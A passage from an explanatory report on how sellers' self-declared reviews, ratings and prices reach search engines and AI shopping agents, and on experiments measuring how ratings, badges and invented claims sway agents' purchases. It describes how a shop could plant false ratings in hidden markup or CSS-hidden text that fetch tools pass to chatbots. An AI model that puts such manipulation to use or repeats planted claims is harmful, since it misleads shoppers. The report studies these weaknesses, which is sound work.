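This rule is much easier to enforce on a large scale than a ban on fake reviews, because a program only has to check whether the site belongs to the business under review, not whether the reviewers are real customers. Google applied the change by algorithm and said that no site would get a manual action just for having reviews of its own business.

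But the rule did not cover products. The kettle shop can still collect reviews of its kettles, publish them on its own site and get stars, although it controls those reviews as fully as the plumber controls the ones on the home page. Google did not explain the difference in its announcement. Perhaps it did not want to lose most of the web's product ratings. The exception also gave businesses a reason to copy Tinuiti and label themselves as products.

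Two companies that track search results measured the effect within days. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Data Shows A 4-5 Point Drop In Review Rich Results In Google* (2019), Moz found that the share of results pages with review stars fell from 39.2% to 35.8%, a relative drop of about 9%. RankRanger found a fall from 42.5% to 37.3%, or about 12%. Google was still introducing the change slowly, so the full effect may have been larger.

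These measurements came from outside Google, so they confirm the fall independently. But Moz and RankRanger counted all stars, without separating real ones from false ones. A plumber with 200 real reviews lost the stars along with one who had invented them. The fall shows that Google enforced its rule, but not that the remaining ratings were more honest. Product ratings may not have changed at all.

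### Withdrawing the reward

Google can also stop displaying a type of markup. In August 2023, it restricted rich results from FAQ markup, which let a site show questions and answers in its listing, to well-known, authoritative government and health sites. It also limited rich results from HowTo markup, which described the steps of a task, to desktop computers. The following month it removed them from desktop searches too (Google).

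Google's *Changes to HowTo and FAQ rich results* (2023) said the aim was a "cleaner and more consistent search experience". Even truthful questions and answers in a site's listing could clutter the results page. Sites may well have abused the markup too, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

Whatever Google's reason was, withdrawing a rich result removes the incentive to fake it for Google Search, but it also removes the reward for honest sites. Google later withdrew other features. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it dropped seven types of structured data in June 2025, including one for fact-checks, and the remaining FAQ results disappeared in May 2026.

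Markup that Google no longer uses often stays online. In both 2019 and 2023, Google told site owners that they did not need to remove it. The unused markup had no visible effect in Google's results, but other programs can still read it. An AI agent in 2026 could still use a rating that Google decided to ignore in 2019.

Review stars survived these cuts. By June 2026, the Review and AggregateRating labels each appeared on between one and ten million domains. PPC Land argues that reviews are now too widespread for Google to retire, which leaves enforcement as its only option. This slightly overstates the case, since Google can also limit which sites qualify, as it did with the 2019 rule.

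### Fake and paid-for reviews

On 24 July 2026, Google added a rule against "fake or undisclosed incentivized reviews" to its documentation on review stars. An incentivised review is one written in return for a benefit such as money, a discount or a free product. Google's examples of banned reviews are those that do not come from genuine experience of the product, and incentivised reviews where the site does not clearly and prominently disclose the benefit.

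Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Review Snippets Prohibits Fake or Undisclosed Incentivized Reviews* (2026) called this "a pretty obvious guideline". Google's general rules already banned marking up fake reviews, but the part about incentives adds to them. The kettle shop could still offer every customer a £5 voucher for leaving a review, provided it told readers. The rule covers the visible page as well as the markup, so the shop can't comply by keeping the paid reviews out of its JSON-LD and showing them to visitors without a disclosure.

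In *Google Expands Review Guidelines And Warns Of Manual Actions*, Search Engine Journal quotes Google's warning that it may take manual action against a site that breaks the rule, and that the site can ask for reconsideration once it has fixed the problem. The penalty is the same as in 2014, and offenders are still hard to find because Google's test can check whether a review has an author and a rating in the right format, but not whether the author received a voucher.

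In November 2025, Google emailed merchants to say that they must tag every incentivised review in the data they send (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Email*, 2025). This tag is also self-declared metadata. Like the "sponsored" label on paid links, it puts an honest site at some disadvantage, and a dishonest site can leave it out.

Google can police reviews on Google Maps much more easily, because it holds them itself. According to Google figures cited by PPC Land, the company blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its policies in 2025, and published more than one billion. In June 2026 it started asking Maps users whether businesses had offered them anything for a review. It can't easily ask the kettle shop's reviewers the same question, because it may not know who they are.

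Google is the only source for the 292 million figure, which counts only the bad reviews it caught. A rise could mean better detection or more cheating. When Google announced the July 2026 rule, it gave no comparable figure for reviews that shops collect themselves, and said only that the aim was "to improve user review transparency".

### Prices and stock

Google has had better tools for checking prices, because a shop has to tell its customers the real price before they pay. Sellers send Google their product feeds through Google Merchant Center, for use in adverts and free listings. Each row of the feed links to a landing page, the page a shopper reaches by clicking on the product. Google can visit that page and compare it with the feed.

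Suppose the kettle shop's feed gives a price of £39 and its landing page says £49. If the shop has turned on automatic updates, Google can replace the £39 with the price from the page. Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically* says it can do this for price, sale price, stock and condition. Google reads these from the page's structured data and also uses "advanced data extractors". When the feature began, it covered only price and stock and needed schema.org microdata.

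If the prices still don't match, Google can disapprove the product, which takes it out of the listings. According to Google's *How to fix* page on mismatched prices, once the shop corrects its data, Google visits the page again over the next few hours or days and approves the product if the prices now agree. Google can also suspend the seller's whole account over mismatches.

Human reviewers at Google also check some products and flag examples of mismatched prices, which the shop receives in a warning email (Google). Google checks the price at checkout as well as on the landing page. If the kettle costs £49 on its page and £54 at checkout because of an extra charge, the shop has to find the cause and make the prices match (Google).

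The checkout comparison is the strongest of these checks. A shop could put the same false price in its feed and on its landing page, but if it charged more at checkout, Google or a customer could see the difference.

The penalty is also more serious than losing stars. A seller that understates the price of one kettle can lose the listings for everything it sells. Most established shops would lose far more from that than the false price could bring in, but a seller that can open another account under a new name has less to lose.

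Automatic updates happen only when Google visits the landing page, but prices during a sale such as Black Friday can change several times a day. Google therefore tells shops not to rely on automatic updates as their main way of keeping data current. Timing must also explain many innocent mismatches, since Google lists a delay between changing the website and changing the feed as a common cause.

Google can check a stock claim only by comparing the shop's page with its product feed. This will catch a shop that sold out and forgot to update its feed, but not one that says "In stock" in both places when it has none to sell.

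When Google launched automatic updates, it said merchants in the trial had seen a 50% reduction in price-related problems, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords PLAs Automatic Item Updates*. Google has published nothing this specific about false ratings. However, the merchants had chosen to take part, and the figure doesn't separate stale prices from deliberate deception. It is decent evidence that the updates helped cooperative shops stay accurate, but much weaker evidence that they stopped cheats.

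### The law on fake reviews

Shops have legal duties on reviews whether or not they want stars in Google's search results. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that bans creating, buying, selling or distributing fake consumer reviews. It lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. The FTC estimated that the rule could save consumers between $6.64 billion and $17.52 billion a year, according to PPC Land.

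The FTC began enforcing the rule cautiously. In December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the rule, and they are little evidence of whether shops in general have become more honest.

European Union law puts more emphasis on checking who wrote a review. Since May 2022, traders that show consumer reviews have had to say whether they check that the reviews come from people who bought or used the product and, if so, how. They may not present reviews as coming from such people unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check.

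Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive, and has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent both. The rules also cover information that a business derives from reviews, such as a star average. The UK's competition regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

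Unlike Google, a regulator can use the law to demand a shop's records and find, for example, that a shop advertising 2,310 reviews received only 41. But investigations take time, and a regulator can open only a limited number. It also has less power over sellers that are in another country or have closed down by the time anyone complains.

Businesses can also use the law to improve their ratings. PPC Land reports that German businesses have had large numbers of unfavourable reviews removed through the complaints procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act, and that Google Maps responded by showing how many reviews a business had had removed. A shop with 41 reviews averaging 3.9 stars can raise its average to 4.3 by having five one-star reviews removed, even if the remaining reviews are all genuine.

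## How sellers' data reaches AI agents, since 2025

Google could remove undeserved star ratings because it ran both the program that read the markup and the results page that displayed the ratings. But shops' data now also reaches ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and other AI systems, often without passing through Google. Whether a false value reaches an AI system depends on how that system obtains its information.

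Suppose the kettle shop puts its rating of 4.8 from 2,310 reviews in its JSON-LD but shows visitors no stars, which breaks Google's visible-match rule. There are seven routes by which the rating might reach an AI agent:

| Route | Does the hidden 4.8 arrive? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|
| Live page fetch, reduced to text | Usually not | A block of code, if the converter keeps it |
| Raw HTML | Yes | Text, with the field names attached |
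| Screenshot | No | |
| Accessibility tree | No | |
| Search index | It can reach the index, but search companies rarely reveal what the AI model gets | Possibly a parsed field |
| Product feed | Only if the shop also puts it in the feed | A labelled number |
| Commerce protocol | Not in the checkout data | |

### Reading the page itself

When someone asks a chatbot about a web page, the chatbot usually calls a fetch tool, which downloads the page's HTML. The tool converts the HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and passes the result to the AI model, which then has much less to read. Converters often remove all script elements, which hold JSON-LD as well as the page's programs.

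Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch* documents a fetch tool from a toolkit for building agents. In one mode, the tool strips the scripts from a page and gives the agent the remaining text. In its default mode, it passes the converted page to a second AI system, which answers a question about it. The main agent never reads the page, so even a rating that visitors can see would reach it only through the second system's answer.

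By contrast, Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for many websites, has a converter that keeps JSON-LD. According to Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents*, it strips all other scripts but adds the JSON-LD to the end of the text as a code block. The site owner has to turn this feature on, and the agent has to request Markdown. The tool described in ToolRegistry Hub's *Web fetch tool* requests Markdown first and tries other methods only if the site doesn't provide it. The kettle shop could therefore turn on Cloudflare's feature to deliver its hidden 4.8 to agents that use this tool.

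Some agents read the raw HTML, so the model receives the whole JSON-LD block, with "ratingValue" still next to a score such as 4.8. The model could tell from the surrounding code that visitors don't see the block, but only if it checked.

Browser agents operate a web browser much as a person does. Google tells site owners that these agents may analyse screenshots, inspect the DOM (the browser's internal outline of the page) and interpret the accessibility tree, a simpler outline that browsers build for screen readers. A screenshot shows only what a visitor sees, so it includes visible stars as part of the image but omits the hidden rating.

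The accessibility tree also leaves out JSON-LD, but it includes the text labels that shops write for images, which sighted visitors normally don't see. A picture of four stars could have the label "4.9 out of 5". The DOM contains the JSON-LD, but an agent may not look at that part. Google's web.dev guide *Build agent-friendly websites* describes agents using the DOM and accessibility tree to list what they can click or fill in, and then comparing that list with the page's appearance.

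### Two tests that seem to disagree

In October 2025, the search software company searchVIU built a page about an imaginary product, GEO Bears, and stored the prices of its eight versions in different ways. Some prices were in visible text, one appeared only after a script ran, and others were only in hidden markup. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode for the products and their prices. searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* reports that none of the five found the €8.99 price that was only in JSON-LD.

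ChatGPT found the three prices in the page's visible text. Gemini found those three and the one that a script added. Claude found no prices. Perplexity and AI Mode could not answer until they had indexed the page, and then Perplexity found one price and AI Mode found two. The results for the last three systems are much weaker evidence about JSON-LD, because those systems also missed prices that were on the screen.

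Williams-Cook got the opposite result with his fake company, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (February 2026) reported. His JSON-LD block described a T-shirt business as a "MallardEnterprise" and gave its address in invented fields such as "reedNumber" and "puddle". A program that followed the schema.org vocabulary should have ignored all of this, but ChatGPT and Perplexity both returned the address.

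Both results can be true. The fetch tools may have passed on different text, since one converter can delete a block that another keeps, and the tests were four months apart. The questions also differed. searchVIU's page showed several visible prices, so a chatbot could give a reasonable answer from those alone. Williams-Cook asked for a fact that the visible text did not contain, which may have led the chatbots to search the code.

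Neither test can settle which explanation is right, because both examined the chatbots' answers rather than the text the models received. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Raw* describes a better method, extracting the fetch tool's output before the model interprets it. In that test, Anthropic's fetch tool for software developers removed a page's styling code (CSS), whereas Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had been "choked by inline CSS". Two products from one company can therefore give their models different versions of a page.

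The fake address shows that text from a JSON-LD block can reach a chatbot, and that the chatbot may use it even if the markup is nonsense. It does not show that chatbots ignore the schema.org vocabulary because, as Williams-Cook points out, a system could look for valid markup first and read the block as text only when it finds none. The visible page also had no competing address, so the test cannot show which of two conflicting values a chatbot would choose.

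searchVIU did include a conflict, with €11.99 in one hidden format and €9.99 in another, but no system reported either price. Its test has a further limit, which the company acknowledges. It mainly covers live fetching, and markup could still have an effect when a search engine builds its index.

### Later tests and text hidden in plain HTML

Two larger tests in early 2026 support searchVIU's result. In February, ThePricer, a publisher, put product data in 15 formats into web articles and asked 12 AI agents to read them. Its *AI Agents Can’t See 87.6% of Your Website’s Commercial Content* reports that no agent mentioned the product in the JSON-LD. Half mentioned products marked up with microdata or RDFa, which also attaches labels within the page.

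However, an agent can read about a product without mentioning it. One agent mentioned none of the hidden formats when ThePricer asked it to read a page, but mentioned four when asked to find products on the same page. Shopping agents are always looking for products, so asking an agent only to read a page probably understates what they would pick up. Half of the agents tested also missed a product recommendation in plain, visible text.

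In March, Writesonic, which sells tools for tracking what AI systems say about brands, hid 62 invented words in different parts of a page. A chatbot was unlikely to guess a word like MAPLE_01, so repeating it was good evidence that the chatbot had read it. Writesonic's *AI crawler study* found that none of six assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Copilot) reported the word in the JSON-LD or the one in the meta keywords tag. All six reported the word in the microdata, which Writesonic classed as visible text.

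The Chancery Lane Project (2026), which publishes climate clauses for contracts and does not sell search marketing, tried JSON-LD on its website. It found the markup "largely invisible" to AI search tools and got better results by putting the same information in readable text.

These tests suggest that a false rating in JSON-LD won't reliably mislead a chatbot that fetches a page live. But results can change quickly. Gemini ran the page's scripts in searchVIU's test but not in Writesonic's five months later, and Claude went from finding no prices to reading ordinary text without trouble.

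Writesonic found that all six assistants read text that a page's styling had made fully transparent, and five read text that the styling told browsers not to display. A fetch tool that ignores styling cannot distinguish hidden text from visible text. The kettle shop could therefore write "Rated 4.8 by 2,310 customers" in the body of its page, hide the sentence from people, and reach more chatbots than it would with JSON-LD.

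Some hidden text is honest. Websites often put answers to common questions in sections that open when a visitor clicks, and the assistants read those too. A tool that discarded all hidden text would lose these useful answers along with the false rating.

### What search indexes add

An AI system can also get a page from a search index, which may have parsed the markup days or weeks earlier. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners that covers its AI search features. According to the guide, AI Overviews and AI Mode write answers using information from pages retrieved from Google's search index. Google says structured data "isn't required for generative AI search" but recommends keeping it for rich results.

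The markup may still have influence. Ryan Levering, who works on structured data at Google, spoke at a company event in Toronto in April 2026, and Chouinard published photographs of the slides in *Google Search Central Live Toronto slides April 2026*. According to Schema App's *Google Search Central Live Toronto*, Google recommended structured data there because it is more precise than having a language model extract the facts, takes less computing power to process, highlights what matters and can supply details that are not visible on the page.

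The last reason is in tension with Google's visible-match rule. Schema App gives identifiers as an example. A hidden product number is fairly harmless because a program can look it up elsewhere, which it can't do with a hidden star rating. Schema App sells structured data services, so it had reason to emphasise the parts of the event that favoured markup.

In March 2025, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft Bing told a conference in Munich that schema markup helps Microsoft's language models understand content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Confirms Schema Helps Its LLMs (Copilot) Understand Your Content* (2025). Williams-Cook objects that the words people quote from Canel are about telling search engines promptly when a page changes, not markup. He is right about the quotation, but Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing/Copilot use schema for its LLMs* reports that Canel also confirmed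 the statement about markup in the comments on a LinkedIn post.

CarlosFerreiro's forum post *Do LLMs actually read your schema?* (2026) reconciles these statements with the tests. According to the post, search engines parse the markup when they index a page, while a chatbot that fetches the page live sees the markup as ordinary text, if at all. This is plausible, but the author is least confident about the index, where public evidence is scarce and companies have a lot to sell.

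None of these accounts shows whether Google or Microsoft gives its AI models the star rating from a page's markup. In searchVIU's test, after Google had indexed the GEO Bears page, AI Mode identified the product with the JSON-LD price as available but did not give the price. This result comes from one new page on one small site, which is too little to show what happens with a well-known shop.

The index could also affect ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* names Copilot and ChatGPT as users of Web IQ, its search service for AI systems. If the search results included a rating parsed from a shop's page, ChatGPT could receive the rating without fetching the page.

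Google researchers have built an agent that receives parsed metadata, though it searches for research data, not products. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the same 58 searches. One used ordinary Google Search. The other used an index of 90 million records made from schema.org markup, and received each page's metadata along with its address.

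The metadata agent found usable datasets with 65.7% higher precision, but the ordinary agent answered 40% more of the questions. To build the metadata index, Google had to filter out about 80% of the pages with dataset markup because the markup was invalid or misused. An agent reading the web without such a filter would encounter those pages. The filter checks for bad markup, so a false number in a correctly labelled record could still pass through it.

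Microsoft's NLWeb project lets a website answer visitors' questions from its own schema.org data. Its creator, Guha, also helped create schema.org, and a presentation by Schema App quotes him as claiming "No hallucinations because it uses Schema Markup". The markup may well stop a model from making up a rating, but the system will still repeat any false rating the shop has put in its markup.

### Markup and AI citations

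Ahrefs, a search marketing software company, first found that pages cited by AI were almost three times as likely as other pages to have JSON-LD markup. This is weak evidence that adding markup makes AI systems cite a page more, because sites that use markup also tend to be better maintained in other ways.

The company's better study, *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* (Linehan, 2026), followed 1,885 pages that added JSON-LD between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared them with 4,000 pages that had been cited about as often but never added JSON-LD, counting each page's citations for 30 days before and after the change.

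The comparison group mattered a great deal. Citations in Google's AI Mode rose by 43% on the pages that added markup, but they rose almost as much on the others, because AI Mode was growing quickly. Subtracting the general growth left these effects:

| AI system | Change in citations relative to the comparison pages |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | −4.6% |
| Google AI Mode | +2.4% |
| ChatGPT | +2.2% |

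The two increases were small enough to be chance. The fall in AI Overviews was statistically significant, but Linehan does not conclude that markup caused it, since site owners often make other changes to a page when they add JSON-LD.

The study's main weakness is that all its pages already had at least 100 citations in AI Overviews before they added the markup. Williams-Cook reports an objection from the search marketer Gianluca Fiorelli, who argued that AI systems already understood these pages well, so the markup could add little. A little-known kettle shop might benefit more from markup, and it would also have more to gain from a false rating.

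Two other studies add little evidence. Search Atlas' *The Limits of Schema Markup for AI Search* found no link between the share of a website's pages with markup and how often OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity cited the site. It didn't distinguish between kinds of markup or follow sites over time. By contrast, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported that after it changed the markup on one client's pages, visits from ChatGPT's page-fetching program grew by 15.1 percentage points more than visits to comparison pages did. But Seer measured visits rather than citations, and agencies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

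Citation counts are also a poor measure of deception. A false 4.8 rating might move a dishonest kettle shop from third place to first without changing which three shops an AI system cites, and none of these studies would have detected that change.

### OpenAI's product feed

With a product feed, the shop sends each value to the AI company in a named field, so the value arrives whether or not a fetch tool keeps the markup. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Product feed schema* lets the kettle shop enter a `star_rating` of 4.80 and a `review_count` of 2310.

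OpenAI requires these numbers to describe the same set of reviews, which must not include reviews of the store. Sellers therefore may not put a store's delivery rating on every product. They can report store ratings in a separate field, but only if OpenAI has set up their feed to carry it.

OpenAI sets rules for the product feeds that sellers upload, but warns that some invalid values may get through. It rejects a row if the stock status is missing or unrecognised. But if a seller leaves out an item's condition, OpenAI may treat it as new, so the seller of a used kettle could mislead buyers by leaving that field blank.

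OpenAI tells users in its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that "Reviews and ratings are not verified by OpenAI." It advises them to confirm the final price, availability and returns policy with the seller before they buy. This advice does not cover ratings, and asking a seller to confirm its own rating would not help much.

According to the same page, ChatGPT uses structured metadata from sellers and other companies to help choose products, and may also consider reviews. It also generates labels such as "Most popular" from the information it has. OpenAI says these labels are not guarantees or verified statements. A seller's claim could therefore influence a label, and shoppers who haven't read the disclaimer may take that label as ChatGPT's own judgement.

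Earlier versions of the feed relied on sellers even more, accepting a `popularity_score` and a `return_rate` from them. Search Engine Land's *Optimizing for ChatGPT Shopping* noted that sellers might inflate the popularity score, which OpenAI had described as a ranking signal. commercetools, which makes software for online shops, told sellers to calculate the score from sales data or use the product's average review rating. If a seller used a made-up rating, the same false number would appear in two fields and look like two separate pieces of evidence.

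The November 2026 version drops both fields, whose values OpenAI would have struggled to check, but keeps the star rating. In July 2026, OpenAI was still telling sellers that reviews and "performance signals" improved ranking, relevance and user trust. It has not published how much weight it gives ratings.

OpenAI focuses more on controlling who can send a feed. Sellers have to apply for access, and OpenAI can remove a product or ban a seller for deceptive practices. This has the same weakness as Google's preference for reputable sites, since an approved seller can still exaggerate a rating.

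Many shops don't need to apply individually, because Shopify, which provides the software for a large number of online shops, already supplies their product data to ChatGPT through its Shopify Catalog. OpenAI says this helps show products more accurately and completely, but doesn't mention any check by Shopify on what shops claim. Shopify could in principle compare some claims with a shop's orders, since it runs the shop's software, but that doesn't mean it does.

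Google's AI answers can include products from Merchant Center feeds, and Google already checks the prices in those feeds against the shop's pages and checkout. According to Schema App, Google also promised at the Toronto event to publish more validation rules for rich results, written in the languages SHACL and ShEx. Such rules can require a rating to come with a review count or to fall between 1 and 5, and the kettle's rating of 4.8 from 2,310 reviews would meet both requirements.

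### Commerce protocols

A commerce protocol is a set of rules that lets an AI agent and a shop's computers complete an order. In April 2026, Google said that its version, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), would soon power a checkout on eligible product listings in AI Mode and the Gemini app. A false rating in a listing would mislead the shopper before the checkout began.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, covers the product feed, the checkout and the payment. Only the feed includes the rating. When a user decides to buy the kettle, ChatGPT sends the shop the item's identifier and the quantity, and the shop replies with the totals, the delivery options and any messages for the customer.

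The shop's reply has no field for a star rating, but it does include free-text messages, and a shop could use one to advertise its 2,310 reviews. The user has already picked the kettle by then, so the message could only make them less likely to change their mind.

OpenAI requires a shop to pass a series of tests before it can take orders this way. The shop must show that its totals change correctly with the delivery option, that it reports items as out of stock, and that repeating a request does not create a second order. The tests cover how the checkout works, but not whether product claims are true, such as that a kettle holds 1.7 litres or that anyone has reviewed it.

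The protocol could still produce better evidence than the feed. The shop remains the legal seller and handles refunds, but OpenAI tells it to notify ChatGPT when an order's refund status changes. OpenAI could use these notices to calculate a return rate for purchases made through ChatGPT, instead of asking the seller for one. The shop also supplies the notices, so it could omit some, but each concerns a specific order whose buyer knows whether they got a refund.

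## Experiments on how far sellers' claims move AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have shown AI agents the same products many times while changing a price, a rating or a sentence, to measure how each change affects what the agents recommend or buy. Few of these experiments used false claims, and fewer used hidden metadata, but they give some idea of how much a seller could gain by changing a claim it controls.

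### Ratings and badges in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, with listings copied from Amazon. The agent received a screenshot of the page and a request to buy a good one for a typical person. It could not open individual product pages, so it had to choose from the screenshot.

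The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. In each version they shuffled the products' positions, slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only 3 Remaining". They assigned these changes to products at random, so if the agent chose products more often when they had a higher rating, the cause was the rating, not the products' quality.

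They analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose between options. It gives each product j a score, Uj, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, number of reviews, position and labels, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent chooses product j is then

P(j) = exp(Uj) / [exp(U1) + … + exp(U8)]

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a full extra star added 4.913 to the score, so a tenth of a star added 0.4913. That multiplies exp(Uj) by about 1.63. If the agent would otherwise have chosen the product 10% of the time, its new chance is 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.9), or 15.4%. The table gives the same calculation for three changes and three models:

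| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The agents were less likely to choose products labelled as adverts and much more likely to choose products the marketplace endorsed. The scarcity label made little difference to Claude and GPT-4.1, and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose a product. Paying for an advert could still help a seller, because adverts usually come with a better position. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped its chances about as much as halving its price.

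The model also gives an estimate of how much more a seller could charge for a product with a better rating without losing sales. An extra 0.1 star offset a price increase of about a third with Claude, two-thirds with GPT-4.1 and a quarter with Gemini. If the kettle shop's £49 kettle went from 4.7 to 4.8 stars, Claude would choose it about as often at £66 as it did before. Doubling the number of reviews offset an increase of 19% with Claude, 37% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini. A shop that keeps its own reviews could make either change just by typing a different number.

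These figures apply only to small changes. The kettle shop's lie raises its rating by 0.9 stars, from 3.9 to 4.8. For that increase, the formula for Claude gives exp(0.9 × 4.913 / 1.623), or about 15, which implausibly implies that the kettle would sell as well at £750 as it had at £49. The researchers deliberately kept their changes modest, so the results show that ratings matter a great deal to these agents, but not how much a shop would earn from a big lie.

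In a simpler test, Allouah and colleagues showed agents identical products except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. OpenAI's older GPT-4o failed to choose that product 71.7% of the time, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Agents chose the higher-rated product more often when the gap was larger, which gives a dishonest seller a reason to exaggerate more.

The marketplace decides which products get the "Overall Pick" label, and sellers cannot award it to themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent would give the label as much weight if a shop applied it to its own kettle.

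### Pricing a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo studied single-sentence claims that a seller might add to a listing, which they called cues. They wanted to measure each cue's effect in money because counting how often agents choose the product with the cue can be misleading. If two products are otherwise the same, even a trivial difference may decide the choice every time.

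They started with pairs of products that had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added a cue to the description of one product and asked the model which of the two it would recommend to a customer. Then they raised the price of the product with the cue, in steps, until it cost 26% more than the other. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the model stops preferring the product with the cue:

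PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

Here g is the premium as a percentage of the original price, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue at that premium. "Inf" means the smallest premium at which S(g) is half or less. The researchers tested only eight premiums, so they drew a straight line between the results on either side of the halfway point. For example, if a model chose the product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 15%.

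Models tend to pick whichever product comes first, which could distort the result, so the researchers put the product with the cue first in half the trials. They also swapped which product of the pair had the cue. They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Testing one cue on one product category took 1,152 trials per model (six pairs, eight premiums and 24 repetitions), and the whole study took 113,472 trials with seven models.

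GPT-4o, the only one of the seven to go through the full set of cues, gave these results for headphones:

| Cue | Price-equivalent | On a $100 product |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | $0.70 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | $1.30 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $1.60 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | $12.90 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | $19.80 |
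| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | $21.40 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions, so the cues in those conditions looked about equally strong. But their price-equivalents, the price increases that cancel a cue's advantage, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Suppose two pairs of headphones both cost $100. GPT-4o would nearly always choose the pair marked "Only a few left in stock", but that pair would lose its advantage once its price reached $101.60, compared with $121.40 for a pair with the claim about 100,000 customers.

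A neutral factual sentence also won almost every time at equal prices, but was worth only 2% in price. Experiments that report only how often a claim wins can therefore mislead, because a high rate may mean that the agent had no other basis for choosing.

The size of the claim mattered more than whether the seller made one. Raising the claimed number of customers from 1,000 to 10,000 and adding "best-selling" increased the price-equivalent from 1.3% to 12.9%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the wording because both changed together, but a seller inventing a claim can change both for free.

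GPT-4o's choices also depended on whether an endorsement was relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" had an effect of only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while a version naming suitable experts had an effect of 21.6%. A seller who invented an endorsement would therefore have to match it to the product, which isn't hard to do.

The researchers also combined three cues from different families and found no sign that any cue strengthened or weakened another. A seller could perhaps estimate the value of several claims by adding their separate values. But the test used only six pairs of products, so it could have missed a moderate interaction.

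The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the cues. For the claim about 10,000 customers, results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rephrasing the request to the model changed the results for the strongest cues by up to about eight percentage points. The finding that this claim was worth much more than a scarcity notice is therefore safer to rely on than the estimate that it was worth $12.90.

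### Different models, different weaknesses

The other models' price-equivalents for headphones were often very different from GPT-4o's:

| Model | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Experts | Few left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
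| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Buecheler and colleagues separately tested another model, Jev from TypeSafe AI, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev ignored most of the cues, but deceiving it was still worthwhile given enough customers.

Two of the seven main models are missing from the table. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time, so its answers were almost useless for measuring the effect of the cues. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose products with strong customer claims when they cost more than twice as much, but price had little effect on its choices in general. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time.

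Nova Micro's result shows why models are hard to compare by price-equivalent. A high figure can mean that the claim strongly influences the model, that the model is not very sensitive to price, or both. Conversely, Claude Sonnet had a low figure for the expert endorsement even though it favored the endorsed product at equal prices, because it switched as soon as that product cost slightly more. A false endorsement could still win a sale from Claude if the seller matched its competitor's price.

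The text models in this study and the three models in the main ACES experiment are older than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be harder to influence, but these experiments didn't test them, and an update can change a bias without removing it. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of the page, while the official release favored the top row. Sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products even though no seller had changed anything.

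MIT Media Lab has tested a wider range of agents with ABxLab, a tool that alters the HTML of existing web pages. In over 80,000 experiments, the lab's researchers changed prices, ratings and persuasive messages for 17 agents and compared the agents' choices with those of people. Product order, ratings, prices and messages all strongly affected the agents' choices. The project's site describes the agents as following "brittle simple heuristics". That fits the ACES results, where a model could be very sensitive to ratings on average and still miss the best-rated of several otherwise identical products.

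### What users and sellers can change

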